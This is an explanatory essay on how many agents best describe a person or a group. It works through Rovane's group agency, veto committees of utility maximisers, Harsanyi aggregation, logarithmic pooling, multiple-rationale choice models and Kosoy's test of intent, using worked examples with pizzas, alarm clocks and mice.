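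Team reasoning leaves open how much of a person's thinking belongs to the team. The philosopher Carol Rovane (1997) argues in *The Bounds of Agency* that the limits of an agent depend on a commitment to overall rational unity. An agent tries to make its beliefs and goals consistent and to do whatever they favour when taken together. On her view, several people who share such a commitment can form one agent, and a person with several separate commitments can contain more than one. A review of the book in Metapsychology contrasts this view with John Locke's, which bases personhood on the unity of consciousness.

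Rovane's example of a group agent is a philosophy department choosing the requirements for its doctoral programme. Members who vote for the same requirement may have different reasons, so a series of votes could produce a programme that nobody can justify as a whole. Instead, the members could pool every relevant consideration and work out together which programme those considerations support overall. Rovane opposed any standard requirement except the dissertation. In such a meeting, she would still help to weigh a language requirement against time for philosophy, though she would dismiss the question if the decision were hers alone. She concludes that the part of her thinking that serves the department is literally the department's.

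Rovane also describes a student who lives in a traditional immigrant home and attends an elite high school in New York. If the student decides what to do at home and at school from two separate points of view, she thinks there may be two agents in one human being. Sharing many beliefs doesn't make them one agent, because any two people share many beliefs.

The woman with the alarm clock, by contrast, is cross with herself at eight in the morning, so she accepts that she failed by her own standards. Rovane's test would count her as a single agent who broke her commitment. This makes the test useful for deciding whom to argue with or hold responsible, but less useful for predicting when she will get up, because we may still need different models of her for the evening, when she sets the alarm, and the morning, when she sleeps through her plan.

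The department's thinking may also still be Rovane's. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, developed political doubts about their work, and some felt they ought to leave. To decide this, a scientist has to judge the group's work by her own standards, which suggests she can treat the work as her own even while she does it for the group. Rovane could answer that this judgement comes from a separate, smaller agent in the same human being. But that description would be of little use to an observer unless the two agents made predictably different choices.

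According to Rovane, if people pooled all their thinking, they would stop being separate agents and become one agent with several bodies. Roelofs argues instead that a whole and its parts can be agents at the same time. His example of a "seamless" collective is an imaginary couple, Alfie and Bettie, who regard their two bodies much as other people regard their limbs. If such a couple could still be two agents, then feeling like one agent would not rule out having others inside us. Roelofs acknowledges that this argument shows only what is possible and can't establish that human minds are actually groups.

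### A notebook and a partner

An agent could extend beyond one brain without including a second one. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga. He always carries it and trusts what is written in it, so they counted the address as one of his beliefs.

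Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a tool can support an agent's thinking without being part of the agent. A blind man's cane helps him find the kerb, but the cane doesn't perceive anything. This dispute makes little difference to predicting Otto's behaviour, because an observer needs to know what is in the notebook either way. The notebook also adds no goals, so there is still only one agent even if Clark and Chalmers are right.

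Otto might instead rely on his wife to remember addresses. As long as she tells him what he wants to know, an observer could treat her memory like the notebook. But if she dislikes the museum and sends him to the park, the observer also needs to know what she wants.

### Whether only individuals act

Whenever a group does something, some individual performs the action. For a court to sign a judgment, for example, somebody has to write a signature. A critic may therefore say that "the firm wants to expand" is only a convenient way of describing what its managers and employees want and do.

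This argument would also imply that people are not agents, because they too act through their parts. When the woman with the alarm clock reaches for it, nerve cells fire and muscles contract, but it is still useful to say that she wants to get up. Employees differ from nerve cells, though, because they can read the firm's plan, disagree with it and resign. They also have other goals that can disrupt the firm's plans, so firms tend to be leakier abstractions than people, to use Sotala's term.

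A group description is most useful when the group's behaviour stays the same while its members change. Suppose a bank refuses to lend anyone more than four times their salary. A customer who knows the policy can predict the answer without knowing who works there, and the prediction may still hold after every employee has been replaced. Knowing the staff's private opinions would help much less. The critic can reply that a full account of each employee's beliefs, including beliefs about the bank's rules, would predict the same refusal, but that account would need far more information, as would a prediction from the woman's nerve cells.

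Many collections of people don't meet this standard. In *Collective Wisdom*, List explains that a random crowd of pedestrians is not a group agent because it has no procedure for forming joint judgements, whereas an expert panel or a court does. A market coordinates its traders through prices, but there may be no single utility function that describes it. Coordinated movement is also poor evidence of group agency, because individuals can move together just by reacting to one another. Formal tests for collective intent have to distinguish this from a shared goal.

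The best description of some groups depends on what the observer wants to predict. A supermarket may need only one utility function to predict how much food a couple will buy next week. But if a government wants to predict what the couple will buy when it pays a benefit to the wife instead of the husband, it needs to model two people and the balance of influence between them.

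## Describing one person as a committee of utility maximisers

Economists who describe a couple with two utility functions and a balance of influence can use the same mathematics for one person. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth proposed that a person resembles a committee of utility maximisers who can each veto any change. The veto is one kind of aggregation rule, a process that turns the wants of several members into one action. The choice of rule matters because the same members can behave like one coherent agent under one rule and cycle between the same options under another.

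### Two members with vetoes

Wentworth's example is a diner who can have a plain cheese pizza, pepperoni, mushroom, or both toppings. He prefers any topping to none, and both toppings to one. But he won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

The diner is not indifferent between mushroom and pepperoni. Suppose the restaurant also sells a pizza with extra pepperoni. He prefers it to ordinary pepperoni, but he still won't trade mushroom for extra pepperoni, or extra pepperoni for mushroom. No utility function can represent this as indifference, because it would have to give mushroom the same number as both pepperoni pizzas while giving extra pepperoni a higher number than ordinary pepperoni.

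A committee of two can. One member wants only pepperoni and the other wants only mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Extra pepperoni | 2 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Pepperoni and mushroom | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap unless it would leave a member worse off. It therefore swaps plain cheese for anything else on the menu. It won't swap mushroom for extra pepperoni, or the reverse, because the member who prefers the current pizza would lose.

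Since no swap leaves either member worse off, no series of swaps can leave the diner with a pizza he likes less than his first. But a diner who was willing to swap between unranked pizzas could trade extra pepperoni for mushroom, then mushroom for ordinary pepperoni, and end up with a worse pizza than he started with.

People tend to keep what they already have, which economists call status quo bias. This could be because their preferences are incomplete, or because they dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. A refusal to swap is therefore weak evidence that a person is a committee of utility maximisers.

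### How many members a committee needs

The order dimension of a person's preferences is the smallest number of committee members, each with a veto, whose rankings reproduce those preferences. The person prefers B to A if and only if at least one member ranks B higher and none ranks it lower. The diner's preferences have order dimension 2. One member would not be enough, because a single ranking compares every pair of options and the diner's preferences do not.

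Some preferences require more than two committee members. Suppose the toppings are peppers, mushrooms and olives, and a diner accepts a swap only if the new pizza has everything the old one had and something extra. Three members who each want a different topping reproduce this behaviour, but two members cannot. The diner won't swap a pizza with only peppers for one with mushrooms and olives, so some member must rank peppers alone above that pair. Likewise, some member must rank mushrooms alone above peppers and olives, and some member must rank olives alone above peppers and mushrooms.

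No member can hold two of these views. A member who ranks peppers above mushrooms and olives together must also rank peppers above mushrooms alone, because nobody objects to adding olives. By the same reasoning, a member who ranks mushrooms above peppers and olives together must rank mushrooms above peppers alone. These rankings contradict each other, and the same argument works for the other pairs of views, so the diner's committee needs three members.

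If there are finitely many options, a finite committee is always enough. With infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members.

### Older work on incomplete preferences

Economists had studied incomplete preferences long before this. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume people can rank every pair of options. He considered that assumption, called completeness, perhaps the most questionable of their axioms, and found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational choice.

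One way to handle gaps is to use a single utility function that matches every preference the person has but may also rank pairs that the person leaves unranked. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function, and Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, calls a similar function for lotteries an "Aumann utility". For the four original pizzas, we could give plain cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. But from these numbers we would wrongly expect the diner to swap pepperoni for mushroom. Exchanging the 1 and the 2 fits his preferences equally well, but then we would wrongly expect him to swap mushroom for pepperoni.

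Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoided this problem by using a set of utility functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for a finite number of outcomes. If a person's preferences over lotteries are transitive, independent and continuous, but not necessarily complete, then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

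*p* ≿ *q* if and only if Σₓ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σₓ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) for every *u* in *U*,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that lottery *p* yields outcome *x*. If the preferences are complete, one function is enough, and this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem again.

The set works like a committee in which any member can veto a gamble. Suppose the diner has mushroom and can swap it for a coin toss between mushroom and both toppings. The pepperoni member's expected utility rises from 0 to 0.5 and the mushroom member's stays at 1, so the committee accepts the swap. If the toss is instead between pepperoni and both toppings, the mushroom member's expected utility falls from 1 to 0.5, so that member vetoes the swap.

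The set of functions is unique only in a limited sense. Suppose a committee of two gains a third member whose utility is the average of the other two members' utilities. Whenever the other two both accept a lottery, the new member accepts it too, so the committee behaves as before. An observer therefore can't use the theorem to count the members.

A version of the theorem fails when there are uncountably many outcomes, as Leonetti (2025) showed in answering a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open. A more important limit for modelling a person's choices is that the theorem assumes all committee members agree on the odds. Wentworth conjectured that a similar committee could represent preferences when members have their own beliefs, but had not begun to prove it.

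### Preferences that depend on the past

A person's preferences may depend on how they reached their present position, which Wentworth calls path dependence. He imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston if they have just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if they have come from Philadelphia. These preferences look contradictory to an observer who records only the person's current city.

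Wentworth removes the contradiction by adding hidden state, a variable inside the system that affects its choices but that the observer does not see. "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" then count as two different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so he has no preference between them, and a veto committee can represent this lack of preference.

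His main example is a financial market, which may have no representative agent, a single imaginary investor who would make the same choices as all the traders together. The hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Suppose Ann keeps three-quarters of her money in shares and Ben keeps a quarter of his. With $100 each, they own $100 of shares between them. If Ann wins $50 from Ben in a bet, they will own $125 of shares, although prices and their total wealth haven't changed. If they both kept half their money in shares, the bet would make no difference, and a single investor with $200 could represent them.

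Wentworth thinks human behaviour also depends heavily on the past, and suggests it usually approximates the choices of a committee. But an observer can remove almost any contradiction by adding hidden state. The academic who paid the dean $60 to end up with his original contract would look consistent if we treated "full professor" and "full professor after three swaps" as different states. This is the problem Broome found with redescribing outcomes. To avoid it, an observer should add hidden state only if there is some other way to identify it, as there is with a trader's bank balance or a person's hunger.

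Without hidden state, the veto-committee model predicts that people get stuck, not that they reverse their plans. Under this model, the woman with the alarm clock might never ask her neighbour to knock, but she would not pay him a dollar to knock and another dollar to go away, because some member would have vetoed one of the payments. The model fits her less well than it fits a man who can't decide whether to leave his job.

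One comment on *Why Subagents?* similarly argues that unanimity seems to describe an unusually unified mind, whereas people who act against their own judgement seem to have factions fighting for control. Another commenter suggested that a decision needs agreement only from the members strong enough to block it. This is more realistic, but the observer then also has to know which members can block each decision.

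### A contract between the members

Wentworth later concluded that a veto committee would not be stable. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that its members have a reason to sign a contract that turns them into a single utility maximiser. Wentworth credits the idea to a colleague's objection.

In one example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another. Either can veto a swap.

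| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree that John will stop vetoing the first swap if David stops vetoing the second. They would then share a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

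Whether John and David both gain from giving up their vetoes depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and a 3/4 chance that they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses the anchovy he loves too often to gain. They can solve this with a randomised contract, in which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/3.

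| Agreement | Pizza they end up with | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | Mushroom 1/4, anchovy 3/4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | Anchovy 1/4, pepperoni 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Randomised contract | Anchovy 3/4, pepperoni 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Under the randomised contract, they have anchovy exactly as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. Since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, both gain.

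Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever the committee prefers B to A and leaves a third option, C, unranked against both. The members can allow some swaps from A to C and some from C to B, with the probabilities chosen so that they end up with C as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get B instead of A.

If there is no such third option, the preferences already fit a utility function in a slightly broad sense. The options fall into groups, and each group gets one number. The agent prefers every option in a higher group to every option in a lower one, but may refuse to swap within a group unless someone offers a small incentive. By this definition, Wentworth's original diner was a utility maximiser, with 0 for plain cheese, 1 for each single topping and 2 for both, and a committee becomes necessary only when extra pepperoni is added.

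The argument applies to markets too. If traders can write any contracts they like, they should keep making deals until the market has a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell tease economists who deny that one exists by asking, "why ain't you rich yet?", since anyone who could arrange the missing contracts could charge for doing so. But writing and enforcing those contracts may cost more than the traders would gain, in which case it makes sense for them to leave the market as it is.

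### Whether parts of a person can make such a contract

David and John must agree about how likely each offer is. Otherwise there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they might be able to bet on their disagreement instead. Parts of one person are more likely to agree than two friends are, because they mostly share the same memories and senses. Even patients who report separate identities recognise much of what another identity learned. However, beliefs could still differ between states, because a person may predict next week's appetite differently when hungry than after lunch.

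The members must also look ahead when they sign the contract. This is a problem for the original example, because David and John think about the future when making the contract but ignore it when trading. If they thought ahead while trading, they might accept a mushroom pizza to exchange later for sausage. The value of mushroom would then change as time to trade ran out, or as they learned what other people wanted. A lasting contract would have to specify what to do in each of these situations. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument doesn't yet cover this.

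A person's parts differ greatly in foresight. The evening planner can bargain, but a habit can't, because it can't foresee next week's offers. Evolution or learning might instead favour brains whose parts already act as if they had made a good bargain. This arrangement would suit the conditions in which it developed, but might work badly in new ones.

Enforcement is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the woman's planner and sleeper agree that she will get up at six on weekdays and sleep late at weekends. At six on Monday, the sleeper can break the agreement and enjoy the warm bed immediately. No court will enforce the agreement, so the woman has to rely on tricks such as moving the clock, or on Ainslie's fragile personal rules.

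The contract argument is therefore weaker for a person than for two firms with lawyers. It gives a reason to expect internal conflicts to shrink when a person faces the same choices repeatedly and can remember what she did, but little reason to expect them to disappear.

### Majority votes and weighted sums

A committee could also vote. Suppose a woman compares three flats by rent, size and distance from work, and between any two chooses the one that is better on more criteria.

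| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
| Distance | C | A | B |

Flat A beats B on rent and distance, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and distance. Her choices therefore form a cycle, as the three friends' majority votes did. In 1954 Kenneth May published an experiment on such cycles in individual choice. As with Tversky's lotteries, a cycle in someone's answers might instead come from a ranking that changes between questions.

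If each criterion had a veto, the woman would stay in whichever flat she had instead of cycling, because every move would be to a flat that is worse on some criterion. The rankings are the same in both cases, so an observer who knew them would still need to know the aggregation rule to predict where she will live.

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 when a group must act like a single agent. As Danan and colleagues explain, his theorem assumes that every member has complete preferences that fit expected utility, and that the group does too. It also assumes that if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum,

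*u*₀ = *θ*₁*u*₁ + *θ*₂*u*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ*u*ₙ + *γ*,

where no weight *θ*ᵢ is negative and the constant *γ* makes no difference to any choice.

If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too, so the group's utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Since the group also maximises expected utility, its value for a mixture of two lotteries must combine their separate values in the same proportions. A weighted sum of the members' utilities does this, but a rule such as multiplying them does not.

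With equal weights, David and John's pizzas score 0, 3, 5, 4 and 8 in the order of their table, which gives the same ranking as their contract. Anchovy overtakes pepperoni if David's share of the weight rises above two-thirds, and mushroom overtakes anchovy if it falls below one-third. Once they settle on weights, an observer no longer needs to model them separately.

The theorem assumes that the whole has coherent preferences, so it does not imply that a divided person will act like one agent. Danan and colleagues also note that when people judge the odds for themselves, this kind of aggregation is impossible unless they share the same beliefs.

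Vetoes and weighted sums are two ends of a range. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) describes groups that consider several sets of weights and prefer one option to another only if it ranks higher under every set. A group that considers every possible set of weights is a veto committee, while one that considers only a single set is Harsanyi's single agent. Suppose David and John accept any weighting that gives David between half and four-fifths of the total weight. They will agree to swap mushroom for anchovy, but anchovy and pepperoni will remain unranked. A person's parts might similarly have settled only some of their conflicts.

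A group that must always decide can judge each option by the least favourable set of weights. But this rule breaks the independence condition. If one outcome gives two members utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, each outcome is worth 0 by its least favourable weights. A coin toss between them gives each member an expected 0.5, so the group prefers the toss to either outcome. Danan suggests a two-stage process in which the group follows the unanimous answer when there is one and uses the least favourable weights when there isn't.

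### Coalitions of agents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks Harsanyi's weighted sum is too rigid to describe how agents combine. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and value every slice equally. Their combined agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, and a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them.

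Critics reply that Alice might gladly accept equal weights. The cake would go to whichever of them was cheaper to supply, so there would be more of it, and each would do better on average. Ngo answers that each would then have a reason to lie about the cost, and that whoever ended up with nothing would have a reason to break the deal. He argues that agents who can't trust each other will prefer a procedure in which following the rules is each agent's best option, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose.

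Ngo calls this approach coalitional agency. He treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, and that may themselves be coalitions. In his sketch, the subagents combine their predictions by betting in a market, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on goals. He hopes to show that agents that bargained over how to make decisions would often choose procedures like these, but he describes the work as tentative.

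Private information could cause similar problems inside one brain. In Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo's model of the brain as an organisation, only each system has information about how much it needs, so the coordinator cannot simply add up their needs. But a person can have conflicting motives even if a motive such as hunger is incapable of deception, and Ngo's procedures assume members far more skilled than most parts of a brain seem to be.

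*Hierarchical Agency* also requires such a theory to represent the parts and the whole as the same kind of mathematical object, so that the theory still works when the parts have parts of their own. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail this requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a model that meets this requirement. They represent every agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, and give higher probabilities to the outcomes it favours. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. To combine agents, they multiply the probabilities after raising each to a power that represents that agent's influence:

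*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^*β*₂ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ / *Z*.

The influences *β*ᵢ add up to 1, and dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This method, called logarithmic pooling, is Harsanyi's weighted sum applied to logarithms of probabilities.

Suppose a woman can spend Saturday swimming, working or sleeping, and two equally influential parts of her both like the idea of a swim. The table compares logarithmic pooling with a plain average of their probabilities. The last column gives each part's expected utility, which is the same for both because their preferences mirror each other.

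| | Swim | Work | Sleep | Expected utility for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part that favours work, acting alone | 69.9% | 30% | 0.1% | −0.62 |
| Part that favours sleep, acting alone | 69.9% | 0.1% | 30% | −0.62 |
| Logarithmic pool | 95.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% | −0.53 |
| Plain average | 69.9% | 15.05% | 15.05% | −1.47 |

Both parts gain from logarithmic pooling because it nearly rules out anything that either strongly dislikes. A plain average is like tossing a coin to decide who is in charge, and each part does badly when the other wins. Lee and colleagues prove that a plain average can never help one member without harming another, and that logarithmic pooling can benefit every member only if there are at least three outcomes. With only two outcomes, each outcome's pooled probability lies between the members' probabilities, so at least one member gets less of what it favours.

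These gains depend on how the model defines an agent. A part acting alone chooses at random according to its probabilities, although it would do better by its own measure if it always went swimming. Lee and colleagues show that a part can gain from joining the pool only if the pool chooses less randomly than the part did alone. Some of the apparent benefit of cooperation therefore comes from choosing less randomly, which an ordinary utility maximiser could do without a partner.

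In their model, an agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For instance, a woman might benefit from joining a rowing club that meets at dawn, even though the part of her that wants to sleep does not. Some agents are so incompatible that no choice of influences lets them all gain.

### Whether the members are real

A committee that reproduces someone's choices need not correspond to anything in her brain. Lee and colleagues prove that logarithmic pooling lets us split any agent into as many different subagents as we like. To get two, we start with the woman's overall probabilities for Saturday and choose any positive number for each activity. We multiply her probabilities by those numbers to get one part, divide by the same numbers to get the other, and rescale both so that each adds up to 1. When we pool the two parts with equal influence, the numbers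 cancel and we recover her original probabilities. We could give her one part that loves swimming and one that hates it, or do the same with work, without learning anything about her.

Requiring every member to gain from the arrangement rules out some of these divisions, including those where the parts differ only slightly from the whole. But Lee and colleagues say that the parts in their model need not match anything a person could recognise or find in a neural network. Such parts need not match anything identifiable in a brain either.

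Readers of Wentworth's essay raised a similar worry, that people who talk about subagents in the mind usually mean more than gaps in a person's preferences. Wentworth replied that his theorem still rules out most possible patterns of choice, because they contain cycles, which a veto committee can't produce. He also conjectured that evolution would favour brains that really are built from subagents, because any arrangement of subagents would avoid wasteful cycles, whereas most changes to another kind of brain would introduce some.

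The first reply is right as long as the observer does not add hidden state to explain away every cycle. The conjecture has little direct support. It is also hard to reconcile with Wentworth's later argument, since subagents that could make contracts would tend to become a single agent. If an AI could work out a person's preferences from a complete map of the connections in her brain, he expected it to find several negotiating optimisers rather than one. This was a guess that nobody can test yet.

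To test whether the committee's members correspond to anything in the brain, researchers would have to change one part and see whether the others stay the same. Suppose the committee that best fits a woman's choices has one member whose utility depends on food and another whose utility depends on money. If a drug that suppressed her appetite removed only the refusals that the model attributes to the food member, that member would correspond to something in her brain, though it might be only a part and not a subagent.

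## How many agents a model of a person should contain

A model with enough agents can reproduce almost anything a person does. An observer who adds an agent for every puzzling choice can always explain past choices, but may predict nothing about the next one. The number of agents needed to explain someone's behaviour is informative only if most other possible patterns of behaviour would have needed more.

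### Explaining any choice at all

A customer orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the three dishes fits both choices, but two rankings can fit them if he uses one when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they are not.

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) proved that *n* − 1 rankings are enough to explain a person's choices from every menu that can be made from *n* options, whatever those choices are. A choice counts as explained if at least one ranking places the chosen option above everything else on the menu.

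With three dishes, two rankings are enough. To find them, we take a dish that the customer does not choose from the full menu, such as chicken, and put it second in both:

- steak, chicken, frog's legs
- frog's legs, chicken, steak

When the diner orders steak or frog's legs, the ranking that puts that dish first explains his choice. When he orders chicken, at least one other dish must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts a missing dish first explains his choice. The same two rankings would have fitted his choices just as well if he had ordered steak from the shorter menu.

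There are 24 possible patterns of choice from these menus. A single ranking can explain only six of them, but two rankings picked after the fact can explain all 24, so saying that the customer has two selves rules out nothing. With ten dishes, two selves would rule out nearly every pattern, but nine would rule out none.

Kalai and colleagues also proved that as the number of options, *n*, grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than *n* − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. If someone chose at random from a long list, explaining their choices would almost certainly take the maximum of *n* − 1 rankings. When a few rankings can explain a person's choices, that is therefore evidence of order in them, much as a high efficiency index is when random choosers would fail the test.

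But even when a few rankings can explain a person's choices, those rankings may not represent separate selves. Kalai and colleagues mention people who order the second-cheapest wine on the list. With 16 wines, explaining this habit takes four rankings, although the person may simply suspect that the cheapest wine is undrinkable. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate from a left-to-right line of 100 would take at least 41 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such a voter is better described as balancing two opposed aims in every choice, but their method doesn't allow this because it uses only one ranking to explain each choice.

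The number of agents a model needs depends on the rule for combining their preferences. Order dimension counts agents who can each veto any choice. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* considers another family of rules, in which every utility function contributes to every choice. Under one further assumption, at most five utility functions are generally needed for each "mistake", meaning roughly a choice that a single ranking can't explain. A person with three mistakes might then need as many as 15 functions, which would be a strange description of someone who is nearly consistent.

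The customer who ordered steak may not have two sets of goals. Amartya Sen pointed out that a menu can give a customer information. Frog's legs on the menu may suggest a skilled kitchen, and the customer may always prefer a good steak to chicken, and chicken to a bad steak. In that case he is one agent whose beliefs about the steak change when he reads the menu.

### Whether another agent improves prediction

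A model with more utility functions can always fit past choices at least as well as one with fewer. To check whether the extra functions are useful, researchers usually fit the model to some of the data and test it on the rest. A model that has fitted chance patterns in the data it was fitted to will predict the rest badly.

Another method charges the model for each adjustable number, or parameter. A common version is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978:

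BIC = *k* ln *N* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters, *N* is the number of choices and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to everything the person did. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a woman makes 200 choices among five ways to spend an hour. A model with one utility function gives her actual choices a geometric mean probability of 60%. Adding a second utility function and a rule for switching between the two raises this to 66%, but requires six more parameters. The second function needs four, because we can fix the utility of one activity at zero, and the switching rule needs two, one for the chance of switching in each direction.

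| Number of choices | Improvement in fit (2 × the gain in ln *L*) | Charge for six parameters | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.1 | 27.6 | One function |
| 200 | 38.1 | 31.8 | Two functions |

The second function improves each prediction by the same amount in both rows. It is worth including only with 200 choices, because only then is there enough evidence to justify the added complexity. The best number of functions depends partly on how many of her choices we have observed, so we shouldn't treat it as a count of things in her brain.

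An extra component that improves prediction may also represent something other than a goal. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* describes mice choosing between two ports, one of which gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%. After each trial, the ports had a 2% chance of swapping probabilities. The researchers fitted models with different numbers of internal states and scored them on sequences of choices not used for fitting. A model of a mouse that only wanted water could still need several states to keep track of which port had been giving water more often.

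*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* discusses models in which animals switch between rules for weighing what they sense and what they did recently. In *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024) call the components of their model of rats "agents", but these are strategies, such as repeating the previous choice. An animal can switch rules or strategies without its goals changing.

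*Notes on Compositional Agency* reports Richard Ngo's stricter proposal that a part is a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it takes account of its place in the wider world when pursuing its purposes. The woman's evening planner passes this test, but a record of which port has been giving rewards does not. It would keep the number of subagents low, but would be hard to apply to an animal that can't explain what it is doing.

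### Two players and a coin

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a test for whether several agents also form one agent. She starts by ascribing intent to a decision if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make it the only best option. If ties were allowed, every decision would pass, because someone who valued all outcomes equally would find every option best.

The beliefs may include how the world would respond to each decision. Let *ζ*(*w* | *d*) be the probability the agent gives to world *w* if it makes decision *d*, and *G*(*o* | *d*, *w*) the probability that outcome *o* follows. The decision must then be the only one that maximises

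Σ *ζ*(*w* | *d*) · *G*(*o* | *d*, *w*) · *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over all worlds and outcomes.

In Kosoy's example, each of two players can choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. We can ascribe intent to the first player by supposing that she gets a point if the results match and that she expects the other player to anticipate her.

| Her decision | What she expects the other player to do | Her expected points |
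|---|---|---|
| Heads | Choose tails | 0 |
| Tails | Choose heads | 0 |
| Toss a coin | Toss a coin | ½ |

Tossing is her only best option. The other player's toss makes sense in the same way if he wants the results to differ and thinks she will anticipate him.

But no utility function makes two tosses the only best decision for the pair. Two tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so their expected utility is the average of the four results' utilities. That average can't exceed the highest of the four, which the pair could get for certain by choosing that result directly. So there are two agents here but no group agent. If both players had chosen heads, the pair would have passed the test, because a utility function that ranks two heads highest makes that the only best decision.

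The players' intent depends on the odd belief that their choices are connected. If the first player thought the other's choice had nothing to do with hers, tossing would be worth the average of heads and tails, so it could not be her only best option. The definition requires only that suitable beliefs exist, even if nobody would hold them.

We can apply the same test to the woman with the alarm clock by treating her as two players. The evening player decides whether to set the alarm, and the morning player decides whether to get up when it rings. Suppose we record only the time she gets up. Setting the alarm is the only best option for an evening player who wants to be up at six and expects the alarm to work, and staying in bed is the only best option for a morning player who wants to sleep. But setting the alarm and then ignoring it has the same result as not setting it, so the pair's combined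 decision cannot be the only best one.

This apparent formal proof that she is two agents depends on how we describe the outcome. If we also record whether the alarm rang, a single agent could have wanted to be woken at six and go back to sleep. Broome found the same difficulty with coherence. Kosoy presented the model as extremely simplistic, and it judges one decision at a time, so it does not show which description would predict what the woman does tomorrow.

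### Agents at several levels

Kosoy was responding to *Hierarchical Agency*, in which Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. Kulveit applies Dennett's intentional stance at each level, so a firm and its departments all count as agents if treating each as an agent helps us predict it. He admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a group of agents who merely spend time together.

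On this approach, an observer does not have to find one correct number of agents. Kulveit requires parts and wholes to be the same kind of mathematical object, which would let the observer move between levels without changing theories.

Kulveit also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where a whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. He thinks some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while others try to reach arrangements that suit all of theirs. A higher level need not be more powerful. His example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency of its own, but not much.

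We can use these requirements to compare theories, but not to work out how many parts a person has. Lee and colleagues' pooling method, for example, treats parts and wholes alike but sets no limit on the number of subagents. One reader of Kulveit's essay doubted that a single formal theory was the right aim, because economists and psychologists usually apply mathematics to particular parts of a complex system and use several tools to understand the whole. Kosoy was more hopeful, and thought a good account of when many agents can count as one might show that we can treat people as single agents after all.

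### Counting the goals of mice

Researchers have tried to count goals directly from the movements of mice. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* reports an experiment in which mice spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten were thirsty and could drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not thirsty and had no water in the maze. The experimenters sorted the movements by hand into walks to the water, walks to the exit, and exploring. Even the thirsty mice spent 84% of their time exploring.

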